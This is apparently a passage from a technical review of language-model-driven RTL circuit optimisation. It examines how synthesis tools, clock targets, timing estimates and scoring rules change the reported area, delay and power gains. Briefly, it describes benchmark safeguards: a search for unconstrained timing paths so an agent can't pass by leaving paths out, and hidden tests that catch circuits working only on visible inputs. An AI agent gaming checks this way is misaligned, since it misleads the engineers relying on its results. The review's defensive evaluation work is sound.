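Claude's version of the Wishbone RAM, a small memory, has 17% fewer cells than the reference but takes up 20% more area. Its multiplier has 35% fewer cells and takes up 38% more area. All three generated circuits would rank ahead of their references by cell count but behind them by area.

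Susan and colleagues don't break these cells down by type. More registers are a likelier explanation than larger, faster gates, which Genus had little need to use because both versions of the memory met the 100 MHz clock with more than 6 ns to spare.

Xu and colleagues' results show the same mismatch. Making the clock domains more complex produced 2.5 times as many cells in Yosys but only 4% more area. Part of this difference may be due to when Yosys counts the cells. Before it chooses gates from the library, it treats a whole 32-bit adder as one cell, so a count at that point is a poor measure of silicon area.

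Researchers still compare designs by cell count. In *RTLScout*, Arnold, Amaudruz and colleagues (2026) report that their system's designs used an average of 25.8% fewer Yosys cells than RTLRewriter's solutions to 14 problems from the RTLRewriter benchmark. The average gives every problem the same weight, whatever its size. On one problem the count fell from 42 cells to about 7, a reduction of 84%. On another it fell from 14,674 to about 11,000, a reduction of only 25% even though it removed over 3,600 cells. A third problem can't be improved because its circuit is a single cell.

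### Eleven larger designs

The RTLRewriter circuits are mostly small. In *CktEvo*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested rewriting on 11 multi-file open-source designs, including processors, a USB interface and an Ethernet controller. The designs range from 611 to 12,285 lines of code.

Their system reads the synthesis reports to find the slowest paths and the largest modules, then prompts a language model to change the code responsible. The system accepts a change only if Formality proves it equivalent. The goal is a lower area-delay product, and the search stops after 50 rounds or four hours.

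With Yosys as the synthesis tool, DeepSeek-V3 lowered the area-delay product by 10.50%, Qwen3-Coder by 9.47% and GPT-4o by 9.23%. When Shi and colleagues repeated the DeepSeek-V3 search with compile_ultra instead of Yosys, the reduction was 1.77%. All four figures are geometric means over the 11 designs, with the same 130-nanometre library.

| | Yosys | compile_ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Area of the original designs (µm²) | 132,931 | 33,224 |
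| Delay of the original designs (ns) | 9.01 | 3.16 |
| Area saved by rewriting | 2.80% | 0.77% |
| Delay saved by rewriting | 7.92% | 1.01% |
| Area-delay product saved by rewriting | 10.50% | 1.77% |

Even the 1.77% comes largely from one design, an audio circuit whose delay fell by nearly 11%. The other ten improved by about 0.8% on average, and three didn't improve at all. According to Shi and colleagues, the commercial tool often reduced the old and new code to the same netlist.

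In Yosys, rewriting a hardware security module cut its delay from 11.61 to 7.55 ns, the largest improvement in the benchmark. The commercial tool got 2.88 ns from the original code, and rewriting didn't shorten that. Shi and colleagues had switched on retiming, which lets the tool move registers along a path to even out the delays on either side. Retiming can help with long chains of logic that a language model would otherwise have to break up by rewriting the code.

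Changing the tool had a far larger effect than changing the code. On the original code, compile_ultra gave an area-delay product 91% lower than Yosys did. A gap this large probably reflects how the two flows were set up as well as how strong their optimisers are. For example, the Ethernet controller's delay was 85.79 ns with Yosys and 3.27 ns with compile_ultra, which could happen if the Yosys flow left a single weak gate driving a very large number of others.

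Shi and colleagues ran the search again with feedback from Design Compiler, so the 1.77% is the best saving that search could find. It doesn't measure how well designs chosen with Yosys carry over to Design Compiler. Measuring that would require synthesising the final designs from the Yosys search with compile_ultra. The saving would probably be smaller still, since nothing in that search favoured changes that help in the commercial tool, and some designs might get worse. The four-hour limit could also have lowered the 1.77%, because a slower synthesis tool leaves time for fewer attempts.

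These models are from 2024 and 2025, and most of their changes were local, such as flattening nested conditions and merging states. Shi and colleagues think that larger gains with commercial tools will require changes to the architecture. Cheng and colleagues planned the computation first and made an MD5 circuit more than five times smaller when synthesized with compile_ultra, which suggests that Shi and colleagues are right.

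### When the tool makes little difference

Two other studies found that results hardly depend on the synthesis set-up. Abdelatty and colleagues synthesised Pluto's inefficient circuits and the engineers' improved versions with both Yosys and Genus, using a 130-nanometre and a 65-nanometre library. The improved versions kept their advantage in area, delay and power. Abdelatty and colleagues show this in plots but don't quantify how closely the tools agree.

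Fu and colleagues synthesised every passing design from their 32 models again with two further cell libraries, one for a 130-nanometre process and one for a much older 350-nanometre process. The ranking of the models stayed almost the same, with a rank correlation above 0.99. If $d_i$ is the number of places that model $i$ moves between two rankings of $n$ models, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

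With 32 models, $\rho$ stays high even if many of them change rank slightly. If the first and second models swapped places, then the third and fourth, and so on down the list, $\rho$ would still be 0.994. But the measured $\rho$ does rule out large changes in rank.

These findings don't contradict the RTLRewriter re-test, because the three studies compared different things.

Pluto's engineers made changes that synthesis can't easily make for itself, such as storing fewer bits or sharing one adder among several instructions. They synthesised each version to confirm that it saved something before adding it to the benchmark. Many of RTLRewriter's pairs contain waste like the added 0, which a strong tool deletes. RTL-OPT's own pairs have more realistic inefficiencies, and they mostly kept their advantage under compile_ultra. How much of an improvement remains after a change of tool therefore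 depends on the kind of improvement. The experiment with Pluto covers only the engineers' versions, so it doesn't show whether savings by language models would hold up equally well.

Fu and colleagues changed the library of cells but used Yosys to simplify the logic every time. Their index is also relative to a reference synthesised in the same way, so anything that makes all circuits larger or slower cancels out.

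Besides, the ranking of models depends mostly on which designs work, and a new library doesn't change that. Suppose one model solves 80% of the tasks with an average score of 95 for its working designs, and another solves 70% with an average of 98. Their overall scores are 76 and 68.6. To reverse the order, a new library would have to lower the first model's average to below about 86 without changing the second's. Rankings of models can therefore be very stable even if the assessment of many individual circuits changes, so the correlation is reassuring for choosing a model but not for choosing between two versions of a multiplier.

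### Searching code and synthesis recipe together

Engineers can optimise the synthesis tool's settings as well as the code. They can choose which simplification steps to run, in what order and for how long, and this sequence is often called a recipe. Some recent systems improve the code and the recipe at the same time, which can produce better circuits but makes it harder to tell whether a gain came from the code or the recipe.

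RTLScout, the system by Arnold and colleagues, has four phases. An AI agent first rewrites the design in a language based on Python. It then marks parts of the code for special treatment by ABC, the optimiser inside Yosys. Next, the system tries ready-made adders and multipliers from a library. Finally, it runs Deepsyn, an ABC command that tries random sequences of simplification steps and keeps the smallest result.

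The main test was a multiplier for 16-bit floating-point numbers. The whole process reduced its best area from 116 to 77 square micrometres and its best delay from 1,530 to 949 picoseconds. Arnold and colleagues checked the resulting circuits on all 4.3 billion pairs of inputs, so none of the saving comes from missing functions. They also tried parts of the process separately, which allows a rough division of the credit:

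| | Ordinary synthesis | Intensive synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Original design | 116 µm², 1,530 ps | 89 µm², 1,000 ps |
| Rewritten design | 98 µm², 1,083 ps | 77 µm², 949 ps |

Rewriting the design shortens the delay by 447 ps with ordinary synthesis but by only 51 ps with intensive synthesis. The area saving shrinks less, from 18 to 12 square micrometres. The benefit of rewriting therefore depends on how intensive the synthesis is, as it did in CktEvo, so it has no single correct value.

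The comparisons in the table are not fully controlled. The rewritten design includes arithmetic units from the library, and its intensive version also includes the agent's choices of where to apply ABC. The best area and the best delay can also belong to different circuits. Still, intensive synthesis of the original design achieved 91% of the reduction in delay and 69% of the reduction in area for about $10 in computing, compared with $65 for the full process. Doubling the computing time saved only one more square micrometre, so more synthesis would not have closed the rest of the gap.

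Other circuits divide the credit differently. Arnold and colleagues tested a floating-point adder and two versions of a dot-product unit, which multiplies pairs of numbers and adds up the results. These are the reductions in area-delay product:

| Circuit | Rewriting only | Intensive synthesis only | Full process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating-point adder | 29.3% | 32.7% | 34.5% |
| Dot-product unit, without pipelining | 34.3% | 2.8% | 37.8% |
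| Dot-product unit, pipelined | 14.1% | 10.9% | 22.0% |

Either method alone achieves most of the total improvement for the adder, so the two must largely be removing the same waste. For the dot-product unit without pipelining, nearly all the improvement requires new code. A result for one circuit therefore doesn't reliably show whether the next one needs a better designer or just a longer run of the synthesis tool.

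Arnold and colleagues also report that their multiplier beats one that another researcher synthesised with Genus for the same 7-nanometre library. But the two multipliers differ in both code and tool, so the result doesn't show that Yosys can match Genus on the same code.

Ouyang, Luo and colleagues go further in *LLM-Assisted Co-Optimization of RTL and Synthesis Algorithms via Bottleneck Analysis* (November 2026) and let language models edit ABC's rules. Their system divides a design into regions. For each region, it predicts from earlier attempts whether new Verilog or a modified ABC is more likely to help, and a language model makes the final choice. The system then combines the changes one at a time and keeps each only if it improves the whole design.

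Three regions of a small processor illustrate this. ABC represents logic as a network of two-input AND gates and inverters. The network's depth, the number of AND gates on its longest path, is a rough guide to delay.

- **An addition:** new Verilog reduced the depth from 65 to 45. It computes part of the sum for both possible carries and selects the right one when the carry arrives. Changing ABC reduced the depth only to 61.
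- **Some control logic:** new Verilog left the depth at 13. Changing ABC reduced it to 11, by letting it consider more alternatives for each piece of logic and give more weight to depth.
- **A comparison:** the model spelled out the comparison bit by bit, and synthesis produced the same circuit as before, so the system discarded the change.

Across 16 designs, the average improvement was 1.23% in area, 13.26% in power and 103% in worst slack. All the designs started out too slow for their clocks, so a 100% improvement in slack means a design just meets its clock. Only seven of the 16 reached 100%. One processor pulled the average up with an improvement of about 300%, going from 8.9 ns too slow to 18 ns to spare.

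Ouyang and colleagues compare these results with those of three earlier systems. RTLScout improved the worst slack by 55% on average, and Dr. RTL, another system that rewrites Verilog, improved it by 52%. A system that only modifies ABC improved it by 2%. Ouyang and colleagues classify RTLScout as optimising only the code because it does not change ABC's rules, while Arnold and colleagues describe it as optimising code and synthesis together. RTLScout inserts the netlists that ABC produces back into the design, so the code it optimises already contains some of ABC's output.

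Ouyang and colleagues switched off several parts of their system in turn, but didn't run it with only the Verilog changes or only the ABC changes, so it's unclear how much of the 103% comes from the new Verilog. Comparing their system with others doesn't answer this, because those systems also differ in how they search. They used a commercial tool to measure the finished netlists, not to synthesise the rewritten code. A company that uses Design Compiler could adopt the new Verilog but not the edits to ABC, and it can't tell from these results how much improvement to expect.

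## Timing estimates before and after layout

Ouyang and colleagues measure a circuit's speed both as logic depth in ABC and as slack against a clock. Other researchers use ABC's delay estimate or measure timing on the finished layout. The table lists these measures from least to most complete.

| Measure | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Logic depth | The number of gates on the longest path | Differences between gates, load, wires, registers and the clock |
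| ABC delay | The delays of gates from a real library, sometimes with their load | Wires, registers and the clock |
| Timing analysis after synthesis | Registers, load, a stated clock and a guess at the wires | The actual wires and differences in when the clock arrives |
| Timing analysis after layout | The actual wires and the actual clock network | Whatever only the manufactured chip can show |

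The delay that ABC reports depends on the commands in its script. ABC may use a fixed delay for each kind of gate or adjust for load, the capacitance that the gate has to charge. Yosys normally passes ABC only the logic between registers, so the estimate omits the time that the registers need. *Verilog-Evolve* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) uses this estimate to choose between generated circuits, but notes that it doesn't replace full static timing analysis.

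Static timing analysis also accounts for the registers and a clock period. It covers only paths that have a timing constraint, so a slow path without one can go unnoticed. *CLOSER-Bench* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a planned benchmark for AI agents that design chips, includes a search for unconstrained paths so that an agent can't pass by leaving paths out of the analysis.

The analysis also assumes particular operating conditions. Transistors slow down at low voltage and vary from chip to chip, so engineers check several combinations of these conditions, called corners. Susan and colleagues report synthesis results for one corner, with typical transistors at 1.0 volt and 125 °C.

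Before layout, the synthesis tool has to estimate how the wires will affect timing. Traditionally, it uses a wire-load model, which estimates a wire's capacitance from statistics such as the number of gates the wire connects. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *MCP4EDA*, cite earlier work in which timing after synthesis came within 3–4% of timing after layout in older manufacturing processes. They add that the gap becomes significant at 28 nanometres and below, where wires have a greater effect on timing.

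Checks for data that arrives too soon (hold checks) mean little before layout, which supplies the actual wires and the differences in clock arrival (skew). During layout, the tool first plans rough routes, which it uses to decide which paths to repair, and then draws the exact wires. *A Machine Learning Approach to Improving Timing Consistency* (2023) reports that timing estimated from the rough routes is still inaccurate compared with the final result.

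### Fewer levels but a longer delay

Two made-up circuits do the same job. Circuit A has four gates on its longest path and circuit B has six. Most gates drive two others through 10 micrometres of wire, but one gate on A's path drives 12 others through 200 micrometres. Suppose a gate's delay in picoseconds is

$$d = 20 + 5C,$$

where $C$ is the load in femtofarads. Each driven gate adds 1 femtofarad and each micrometre of wire adds 0.2.

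| Estimate of the longest path | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of gates | 4 | 6 |
| Fixed delay of 30 ps per gate | 120 ps | 180 ps |
| Load of the driven gates included | 170 ps | 180 ps |
| Wires included as well | 400 ps | 240 ps |

Circuit A has the shorter estimated delay only when the wires are left out. With the wires included, its heavily loaded gate alone takes 20 + 5 × (12 + 40) = 280 ps, which is longer than the whole path in circuit B.

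A layout tool would try to repair this, for example by using a gate four times as strong. The load would then add 65 ps instead of 260, but the stronger gate has a larger input, which would slow the gate before it by 15 ps. Circuit A would take 220 ps and be faster again, though it would use somewhat more area and power. Which circuit is faster after layout therefore depends on the repairs as well as the wires.

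Jiang, Yan and Sapatnekar (2024), in *ML-based AIG Timing Prediction to Enhance Logic Optimization*, measured how well depth predicts delay. They compared many versions of one multiplier and found a correlation of 0.74 between the number of levels and the delay after ABC had chosen the gates. One version had fewer levels than the fastest version but over 1.5 times its delay. In another example, two versions of a circuit each had 14 levels and 178 nodes, but their delays were 1.75 ns and 1.33 ns.

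They give two main causes. Gates that drive many others are slower, and ABC merges several nodes into one larger gate on some paths but not on others. When they searched using the delay of the chosen gates instead of depth, they found multipliers up to 22.7% faster for the same area, but each step of the search took up to 20 times as long. These delays come from the netlist, so they don't include the further error from layout.

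### A faster clock and a later answer

Pipelining can shorten the clock period and still delay the answer. If a calculation needs $t_{\text{logic}}$ of gate delay and the designer divides it into $k$ equal stages, each with a register overhead of $t_{\text{reg}}$, then

$$T_{\text{clock}} = \frac{t_{\text{logic}}}{k} + t_{\text{reg}}, \qquad \text{latency} = k\,T_{\text{clock}} = t_{\text{logic}} + k\,t_{\text{reg}}.$$

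With 9 ns of logic and 1 ns of overhead per stage, a single-stage circuit needs a 10 ns clock and produces a result after 10 ns. A three-stage pipeline can run on a 4 ns clock but takes 12 ns to produce a result. The pipeline can accept a new input every 4 ns, so it is better for a long stream of data but worse when each step needs the previous result.

A circuit that runs on a faster clock can still take longer to finish each operation. In *When Is RTL Better?*, Hou and Pan (2026) took two pairs of circuits through layout. In the first pair, one multiplier finishes in one cycle and the other reuses its hardware over 16 cycles. Both work with a clock period of 1.6875 ns, but only the 16-cycle version works at 1.215 ns. Even then, it needs 19.4 ns per multiplication, while the one-cycle version needs less than 1.7 ns.

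The two designs in the second pair compute a checksum, one in a single cycle and the other in 32. Only the 32-cycle version works with a 0.45 ns clock, so it would rank higher if only clock periods were compared. But it is twice as large and takes 14.4 ns to produce a result, about 30 times as long as the one-cycle version, which works with a 0.475 ns clock. Hou and Pan present these runs only as a feasibility study, but the results clearly show why clock periods should be reported with cycle counts.

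Cheng and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing each task's latency and, where it applies, the number of cycles between inputs. For a processor, a test program measures both effects together. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an AI agent that designed a small processor and its layout in 12 hours. The targets were a 1.6 GHz clock, at most 1.5 cycles per instruction, and the best possible score on CoreMark, a standard speed test. The final clock rate was 1.48 GHz.

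### How the clock target changes the comparison

When the clock is loose, the synthesis tool has little need to shorten a path, as with the MD5 circuit. Many reports also give only the worst negative slack, which is zero for every circuit that meets its target by any margin. In the detailed compile_ultra results for RTL-OPT, both versions have zero slack in 30 of the 36 pairs at a 1 ns clock, so those versions can be compared only on area and power.

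*A New Benchmark for the Appropriate Evaluation of RTL Code Optimization* repeats the comparison with a 0.1 ns clock:

| Design Compiler mode | Clock | Improved version better | Trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| compile | 1 ns | 30 | 6 |
| compile | 0.1 ns | 23 | 13 |
| compile_ultra | 1 ns | 35 | 1 |
| compile_ultra | 0.1 ns | 24 | 12 |

With compile_ultra, 11 pairs therefore changed from clear improvements to trade-offs. Just after discussing compile_ultra, the paper's text instead gives 23 improvements and 13 trade-offs, which are the figures for the ordinary compile mode. That probably explains the difference of one.

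The detailed results for the ordinary mode at 0.1 ns show a larger discrepancy. On a strict count of area, power and worst slack, the improved version is better in only 15 pairs, 20 pairs are trade-offs, and the "improved" 16-bit subtractor is worse on all three measures. Ignoring timing losses of 0.03 ns or less raises the number of improvements to 23. The developers may have counted this way, but it could be a coincidence.

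A loose clock can hide a difference in speed between two designs, as with the 64-bit ALU. At 1 ns with compile_ultra, both versions meet the clock, and the improved one is 5% smaller and uses less power. At 0.1 ns with the ordinary mode, the improved version is 42% smaller but misses the clock by 0.74 ns, while the original misses it by 0.51 ns. The improved version's critical path is therefore about 0.84 ns, 38% longer than the original's 0.61 ns. The synthesis mode also changed, so the clock may not account for the whole difference.

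A 0.1 ns clock (10 GHz) isn't realistic either, and none of the 72 circuits in the detailed results meets it. Such a target makes the tool use extra area to gain speed that a real product may not need. *PipeRTL* (2026), which describes a tool for rearranging pipelines, instead tries a range of clock periods for each design and picks one close to the shortest that works. It uses the same period for the original and the rewritten version.

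Even a moderate change in the target clock period can change how much two designs differ in area. Hou and Pan's 16-cycle multiplier is 15% smaller than the one-cycle version at 1.6875 ns and 22% smaller at 1.35 ns, although both versions meet both targets.

A tight target can also make improvements look large. Ouyang and colleagues set each clock so that the original design missed it by about 40% of the period. The critical path then takes about 1.4 periods, so a 100% improvement in slack shortens the path by only about 29%.

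### How well synthesis predicts layout

MCP4EDA, the system by Wang and colleagues, uses layout results to improve synthesis. It first runs nine standard synthesis settings and then runs layout on each result. A language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, reads the final area, power and timing and writes a new synthesis script. The system repeats layout with the new script, usually for three to five rounds. Each round takes one to three minutes on the tested circuits.

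The abstract gives improvements of 15–30% in timing and 10–20% in area, but the averages in the detailed results are 6% and 9%. One circuit, gcd, appears twice with different baselines. Leaving out the row with the slower baseline reduces the average timing improvement to about 3%. Claude did worse without repeated layout feedback, producing delays 4% longer than the best standard settings did. But it also had fewer attempts in that version, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the layout data.

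MCP4EDA shows that layout results can guide synthesis, but not how accurate the estimates made before layout were, because Wang and colleagues report only the figures after layout. The circuits came mainly from OpenCores, and Claude changed the synthesis scripts, not the Verilog.

Studies of ordinary circuits have compared estimates before and after layout. *MasterRTL* (2023), which describes a tool for predicting circuit quality, reports a high correlation between results after synthesis and after placement, with a consistent offset. Layout software improved timing considerably and increased power, while area hardly changed. If the offset is similar for every circuit, early estimates can rank designs well even though the absolute figures are wrong.

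*GraPhSyM* (2023) reports less encouraging figures for adders. Estimates made before physical synthesis, which sizes and places the gates, missed the final delay by 12% on average and the final area by 35%. These averages don't show how often the ranking of the adders changed, because some of the error may have been the same for every adder. The errors are still large compared with some reported savings, such as the 1% reduction in delay that Shi and colleagues got from rewriting code for compile_ultra.

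Layout results vary slightly between runs. Hou and Pan repeated the layout of two circuits with five random seeds each, and the delays varied by 0.6% and 1.0% of their averages. A 1% saving could therefore disappear in a single layout run, even if the synthesis estimate is perfect.

There is very little evidence comparing timing before and after layout for model-written circuits, and none of the three studies below reports both figures for the same circuit. Li and colleagues used layout software to evaluate their two generated multipliers but report only one delay for each. Susan and colleagues give cell counts but no slack for the PID controller after layout. Krishna and colleagues' agent revised its processor when timing after layout showed problems, so the early estimates evidently weren't enough, but their results table gives only the final clock rate.

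Zhou and colleagues plan to compare agents that stop at verified RTL with agents that continue to layout, but have not yet done so. They have tested the layout process on three existing designs. All three finished without violating the routing rules, but two were too slow for their target clocks, including the smallest, which missed by 1.46 ns.

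## How added scores change which design is selected

Estimates of area and delay matter most when a program uses them to choose a design and no engineer reviews the choice. Most systems that do this run a loop:

1. A language model writes several candidate circuits, either from a specification or by rewriting an existing design.
2. Other programs test, synthesise and time the candidates.
3. A rule compares the results and decides which candidates to keep.
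4. The model sees the designs that remain, often with error messages or a list of slow paths, and writes new candidates.

The loop ends after a fixed number of rounds or when the budget runs out. A score determines which design is selected and also influences what the model writes next. In RTLScout, for example, Arnold and colleagues put the name of the target measure, such as "area", in the model's instructions.

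### Three designs and five rules

Suppose three designs pass all their tests:

| Design | Area (µm²) | Delay (ns) | Area × delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| B | 140 | 0.7 | 98 |
| C | 90 | 1.4 | 126 |

A pass/fail gate rejects any design that misses a limit, however good it is otherwise. The tests are one such gate, and an engineer can add another for delay. C is the smallest of the three designs, but a maximum delay of 1.0 ns rules it out, and A is the smallest design that meets the limit.

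*LLM-Assisted Verilog Code Refinement for Efficient RTL Clock Gating* (2026) has one objective, lower power, and several pass/fail requirements. Its AI agents save power by stopping the clock in idle parts of a circuit. A new version must first pass an equivalence check. It then replaces the last accepted version only if it uses less power, meets its timing target after synthesis and is at most 10% larger than the original. Because the area limit is always measured against the original, small increases can't add up to more than 10% over many rounds.

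Strict priority ranks designs by one measure and uses the next only to break ties. It selects C if area comes first and B if delay comes first. Two designs rarely have exactly the same area, so the second measure hardly ever affects the choice.

A weighted sum adds the measures together, which makes the result depend on the units. Adding square micrometres to nanoseconds gives C the lowest total, at 91.4. With the delay in picoseconds, B has the lowest, at 840. Dividing each measure by a reference value avoids this. With A as the reference and a weight of $w$ for area,

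$$\text{score} = w\,\frac{\text{area}}{100} + (1-w)\,\frac{\text{delay}}{1.0}.$$

With equal weights, A scores 1, B 1.05 and C 1.15, so A wins. A wins whenever $w$ is between 0.43 and 0.8, while B wins below that range and C wins above it.

Ranking designs by area-delay product requires no weights and doesn't depend on the units. B ranks first, but its product is 98, only slightly lower than A's 100. If B's delay turned out to be 0.72 ns instead of 0.70 ns, its product would be 100.8 and A would be selected. Delay estimates made before layout are often wrong by more than 0.02 ns.

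The remaining option is to keep every design that no other design dominates, a set called the Pareto front. One design dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. None of the three designs dominates another, so all three stay.

A fourth design, D, with an area of 120 and a delay of 0.9 ns, would also stay on the Pareto front, since it is faster than A and smaller than B. But D can't win on any weighted sum, because it beats A only if area's weight is below a third, and beats B only if that weight is above a half. It also loses on the product of area and delay, which is 108. Yet if a chip needs a delay of at most 0.9 ns and has room for only 130 square micrometres, D is the only design that fits. The drawback of a Pareto front is that someone still has to choose from it, and it tends to grow as people add more measures.

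*EvolVE* reports results for a circuit that performs Huffman coding, a method of data compression. The original circuit measured about 23,900 square micrometres and took 429 ns. When prompted for a small circuit, the search reduced the area to 18,200 square micrometres without changing the time. When prompted for speed, it reduced the time to 339 ns but increased the area to about 29,000 square micrometres. The small version ranks best by area times latency, but only the fast one meets a limit of 350 ns.

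### Four evaluators in Verilog-Evolve

Verilog-Evolve, the system by Pei and colleagues, makes it possible to see what happens as a search gains more scores. It runs three rounds with up to five candidates each. The model writes some candidates directly from the specification, writes others by way of a C-style program, and produces the rest by repairing the current version. Up to four evaluators then examine each candidate:

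- **The functional evaluator** compiles and simulates the circuit. If outputs are wrong, it records how many and gives the model hints, for example about resets or bit widths.
- **The Yosys evaluator** counts cells, wires and the bits those wires carry.
- **The timing evaluator** takes a delay estimate from ABC and also counts registers and logic cells.
- **The downstream evaluator** is for circuits that multiply matrices, an operation known as GEMM that takes up much of the work in neural networks. It counts multipliers, adders, registers and selectors, checks for preferred bit widths, and estimates pipeline depth and area-delay product. It combines these into a downstream score.

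The system then adds up the results, and a lower total is better:

$$\text{score} = P_{\text{func}} + P_{\text{opt}} + \lambda_a A + \lambda_w W + \lambda_t T + \lambda_d D.$$

The two $P$ terms are penalties for failing the functional tests or an optional evaluator. $A$ and $W$ come from the cell and wire counts, $T$ is the ABC delay, and $D$ is the downstream score. The $\lambda$ values are adjustable weights.

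Verilog-Evolve scores each candidate with a weighted sum, where lower is better. A candidate that fails the functional tests can't become the new version, however low its score. Among the candidates that pass, the one with the lowest score replaces the current version only if it scores lower than that version.

The GEMM tasks also have hidden tests, which use randomly generated inputs. The model receives feedback only from the visible tests. The system runs the hidden tests on the winner of each round to decide whether to promote it. A circuit that works only for the visible inputs should fail these tests. If the winner fails, the current version stays, even if the runner-up would have passed.

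### What each evaluator changed

Pei and colleagues compared four configurations on three GEMM tasks: a unit that multiplies 4-bit by 8-bit numbers and adds up the results, a dot product of four pairs, and a converter from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers. The table gives averages over the three tasks.

| Evaluators | Passed visible tests | Passed hidden tests | Cells | Multipliers | Registers | ABC delay | Downstream score |
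|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional only | 91.7% | 83.3% | 182.4 | 4.7 | 18.3 | 6.81 | 4.92 |
| + Yosys | 91.7% | 86.1% | 159.8 | 3.8 | 16.9 | 6.43 | 4.31 |
| + ABC timing | 88.9% | 86.1% | 164.2 | 3.9 | 19.6 | 5.72 | 4.08 |
| + downstream | 91.7% | 88.9% | 151.6 | 2.4 | 21.8 | 5.48 | 3.21 |

The functional evaluator alone gives every working design the same score. Ties go to the earliest candidate, so the search keeps the first working design and may stop there without generating the rest.

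Adding Yosys reduced the number of cells by 12%. Adding ABC then cut the delay by 11%, but the circuits had 3% more cells and 16% more registers, as would happen with pipelining. The downstream evaluator had the largest effect on multipliers, whose average number fell from 3.9 to 2.4, while the number of registers rose again.

The averages could not have changed this much if every configuration had selected the same designs. But the change may come partly or wholly from the evaluators' feedback to the model, which gave each configuration different candidates to select from. An experiment could isolate the effect of selection by generating one set of 15 candidates, scoring it in all four ways and checking whether the selected design changes.

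Written advice may also have contributed to the improvement. Verilog-Evolve keeps files of design tips, called skills, which it adds to prompts and revises after each batch of tasks. In a separate comparison, the downstream score was 3.21 with the revised and validated skills and 4.37 without skills, which is slightly worse than the 4.31 for tests and Yosys alone. The table's last row also gives 3.21, so it evidently includes the skills. If the other rows don't, the table overstates the effect of the evaluators.

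The "downstream" measures are themselves estimates, since the multiplier count, register count and area-delay product all come from Yosys netlists. The multiplier count gives small and large multipliers the same weight. Pei and colleagues didn't use a commercial synthesis tool for these results, and none of the figures comes from a finished layout or a working accelerator.

We should also expect a search that selects for a low downstream score to find one. The 6% reduction in ABC delay after adding Yosys is more informative, because delay was not yet part of the score. The hidden tests are another partly independent check, but the improvement on them is small. All the pass rates in the table are multiples of 1/36. If each configuration had 36 runs, the rise from 83.3% to 88.9% means two more runs passed.

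### Cheap checks before expensive ones

Verilog-Evolve can run every evaluator on every candidate because its circuits are small. For CktEvo's larger designs, Shi and colleagues describe two stages of evaluation. The fast evaluation repairs syntax errors and runs a quick synthesis to remove candidates with basic faults. The full evaluation measures area and delay and checks formal equivalence. It runs at regular intervals and whenever the fast evaluation finds a promising candidate. However, the paper's pseudocode runs synthesis, timing and equivalence checks on every candidate, so it is unclear how much work the fast stage saves.

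Only designs that pass the full evaluation enter CktEvo's archive, from which the search draws its starting points. The archive groups designs by features such as the number of modules, the number of registers and the logic depth, and keeps the design with the lowest area-delay product in each group. A design with a mediocre area-delay product can therefore stay in the archive if its structure is unusual. The search's gain shrank from 10.50% with Yosys to 1.77% with compile_ultra.

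*PRISM* uses measurements that take little compute to choose which candidates to run through Design Compiler. A language model trained on past synthesis results ranks the candidates, and the selection favours those with good predicted results, those with uncertain predictions and those that differ from each other. With the same number of Design Compiler runs, the full method reached a best score of 0.98, on a scale where the original designs score 0, compared with 0.79 for ranking by simple proxies and 0.72 for choosing at random among the candidates that passed simulation. The comparison doesn't seem to count the Design Compiler runs used to produce the ranking model's training data, which covers about 10,000 modules with several variants each.

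A fast check can also reject the best design. In *Mind the Delta*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how well fast methods choose between variants of the same circuit. AI coding agents wrote 330 variants of 43 designs, ranging from small blocks to processors with over three million cells. The correct choice was the smallest variant that met its clock target after full synthesis with compile_ultra.

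None of the ten existing methods tested found the right variant every time. These included Yosys, trained predictors and AI agents that judged the variants by reading the code. In three examples, Claude Opus 5.5 made two correct choices, GPT-6 Astra made one and GPT-6.1 Sol made none. Across the benchmark, the least accurate agent chose designs that were on average 33.8% larger than the best ones. The task is hard because the variants are so similar. Among the large designs, the median difference in area between a variant and its original was only 2.3%.

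Cai and colleagues' own method, DiffScope, starts a full synthesis of every variant and stops the runs that can't win. Design Compiler reports the area as it works, but the early figures can be as much as 2.8 times too high. Variants of one design tend to be inflated by a similar factor, so DiffScope uses the original's earlier run to correct for it. Suppose the original showed an area of 250 at a certain point and finished at 100. A variant that shows 300 at the same point is on course for about

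$$300 \times \frac{100}{250} = 120.$$

DiffScope then lowers this figure by a safety allowance based on other designs. If the result is still clearly above the area of the best finished variant, the run stops. In all 43 families, DiffScope chose the same variant as full synthesis while using 44.9% less computing time.

During its search, *EvolVE* computes an area-latency score with Yosys and a simulator, which is over 30 times faster than using commercial tools. It then measures the finished designs with Design Compiler and PrimeTime, a Synopsys tool for timing and power analysis.

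This later check tests *EvolVE*'s assumption that smaller circuits use less power. It held for three of the six tasks, where area and power both fell. It failed for an image-processing circuit, whose area fell by 6% but whose power rose from 0.45 to 0.50 mW, cancelling out the gain. The search did not measure power, so it could not reject designs that used more of it.

*EvolVE* reports a 17% improvement in the product of area, latency and power across all six tasks. The actual reduction may be closer to 15%, because the paper calculates some percentages relative to the new value instead of the original. For example, the Huffman circuit's area fell from 23,900 to 18,200 square micrometres, a 24% reduction that the paper reports as 31%.

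### Whether to keep faulty designs

All these systems require a working circuit before they reward efficiency. In *COEVO*, Ping, Cheng and colleagues (2026) object that this throws away useful ideas, because a design with an efficient structure and a small mistake may be a better starting point than a correct but wasteful one. They also object to combining area, delay and power into a single number, because this hides the trade-offs between them.

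Their system therefore treats correctness as a fourth measure alongside area, delay and power. A candidate's correctness is the fraction of test cases it passes. A small circuit that passes 95% of them can stay in the search together with a larger one that passes them all, because neither dominates the other. The minimum correctness rises over ten generations according to

$$\theta_t = 0.25 + 0.75\left(\frac{t}{10}\right)^2,$$

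which requires 44% in generation 5, 73% in generation 8 and 100% at the end.

Ping and colleagues illustrate this with a state machine. In the first generation, one design passed 86.4% of the test cases and was 18% smaller than the reference. The model repaired it in the next generation. Later rewrites replaced the state machine with a shift register, a chain of registers that pass bits along, and eventually reduced the area by 43% and the power by 60%. But since the final circuit has a different structure, the example doesn't show that the search needed the earlier, faulty design.

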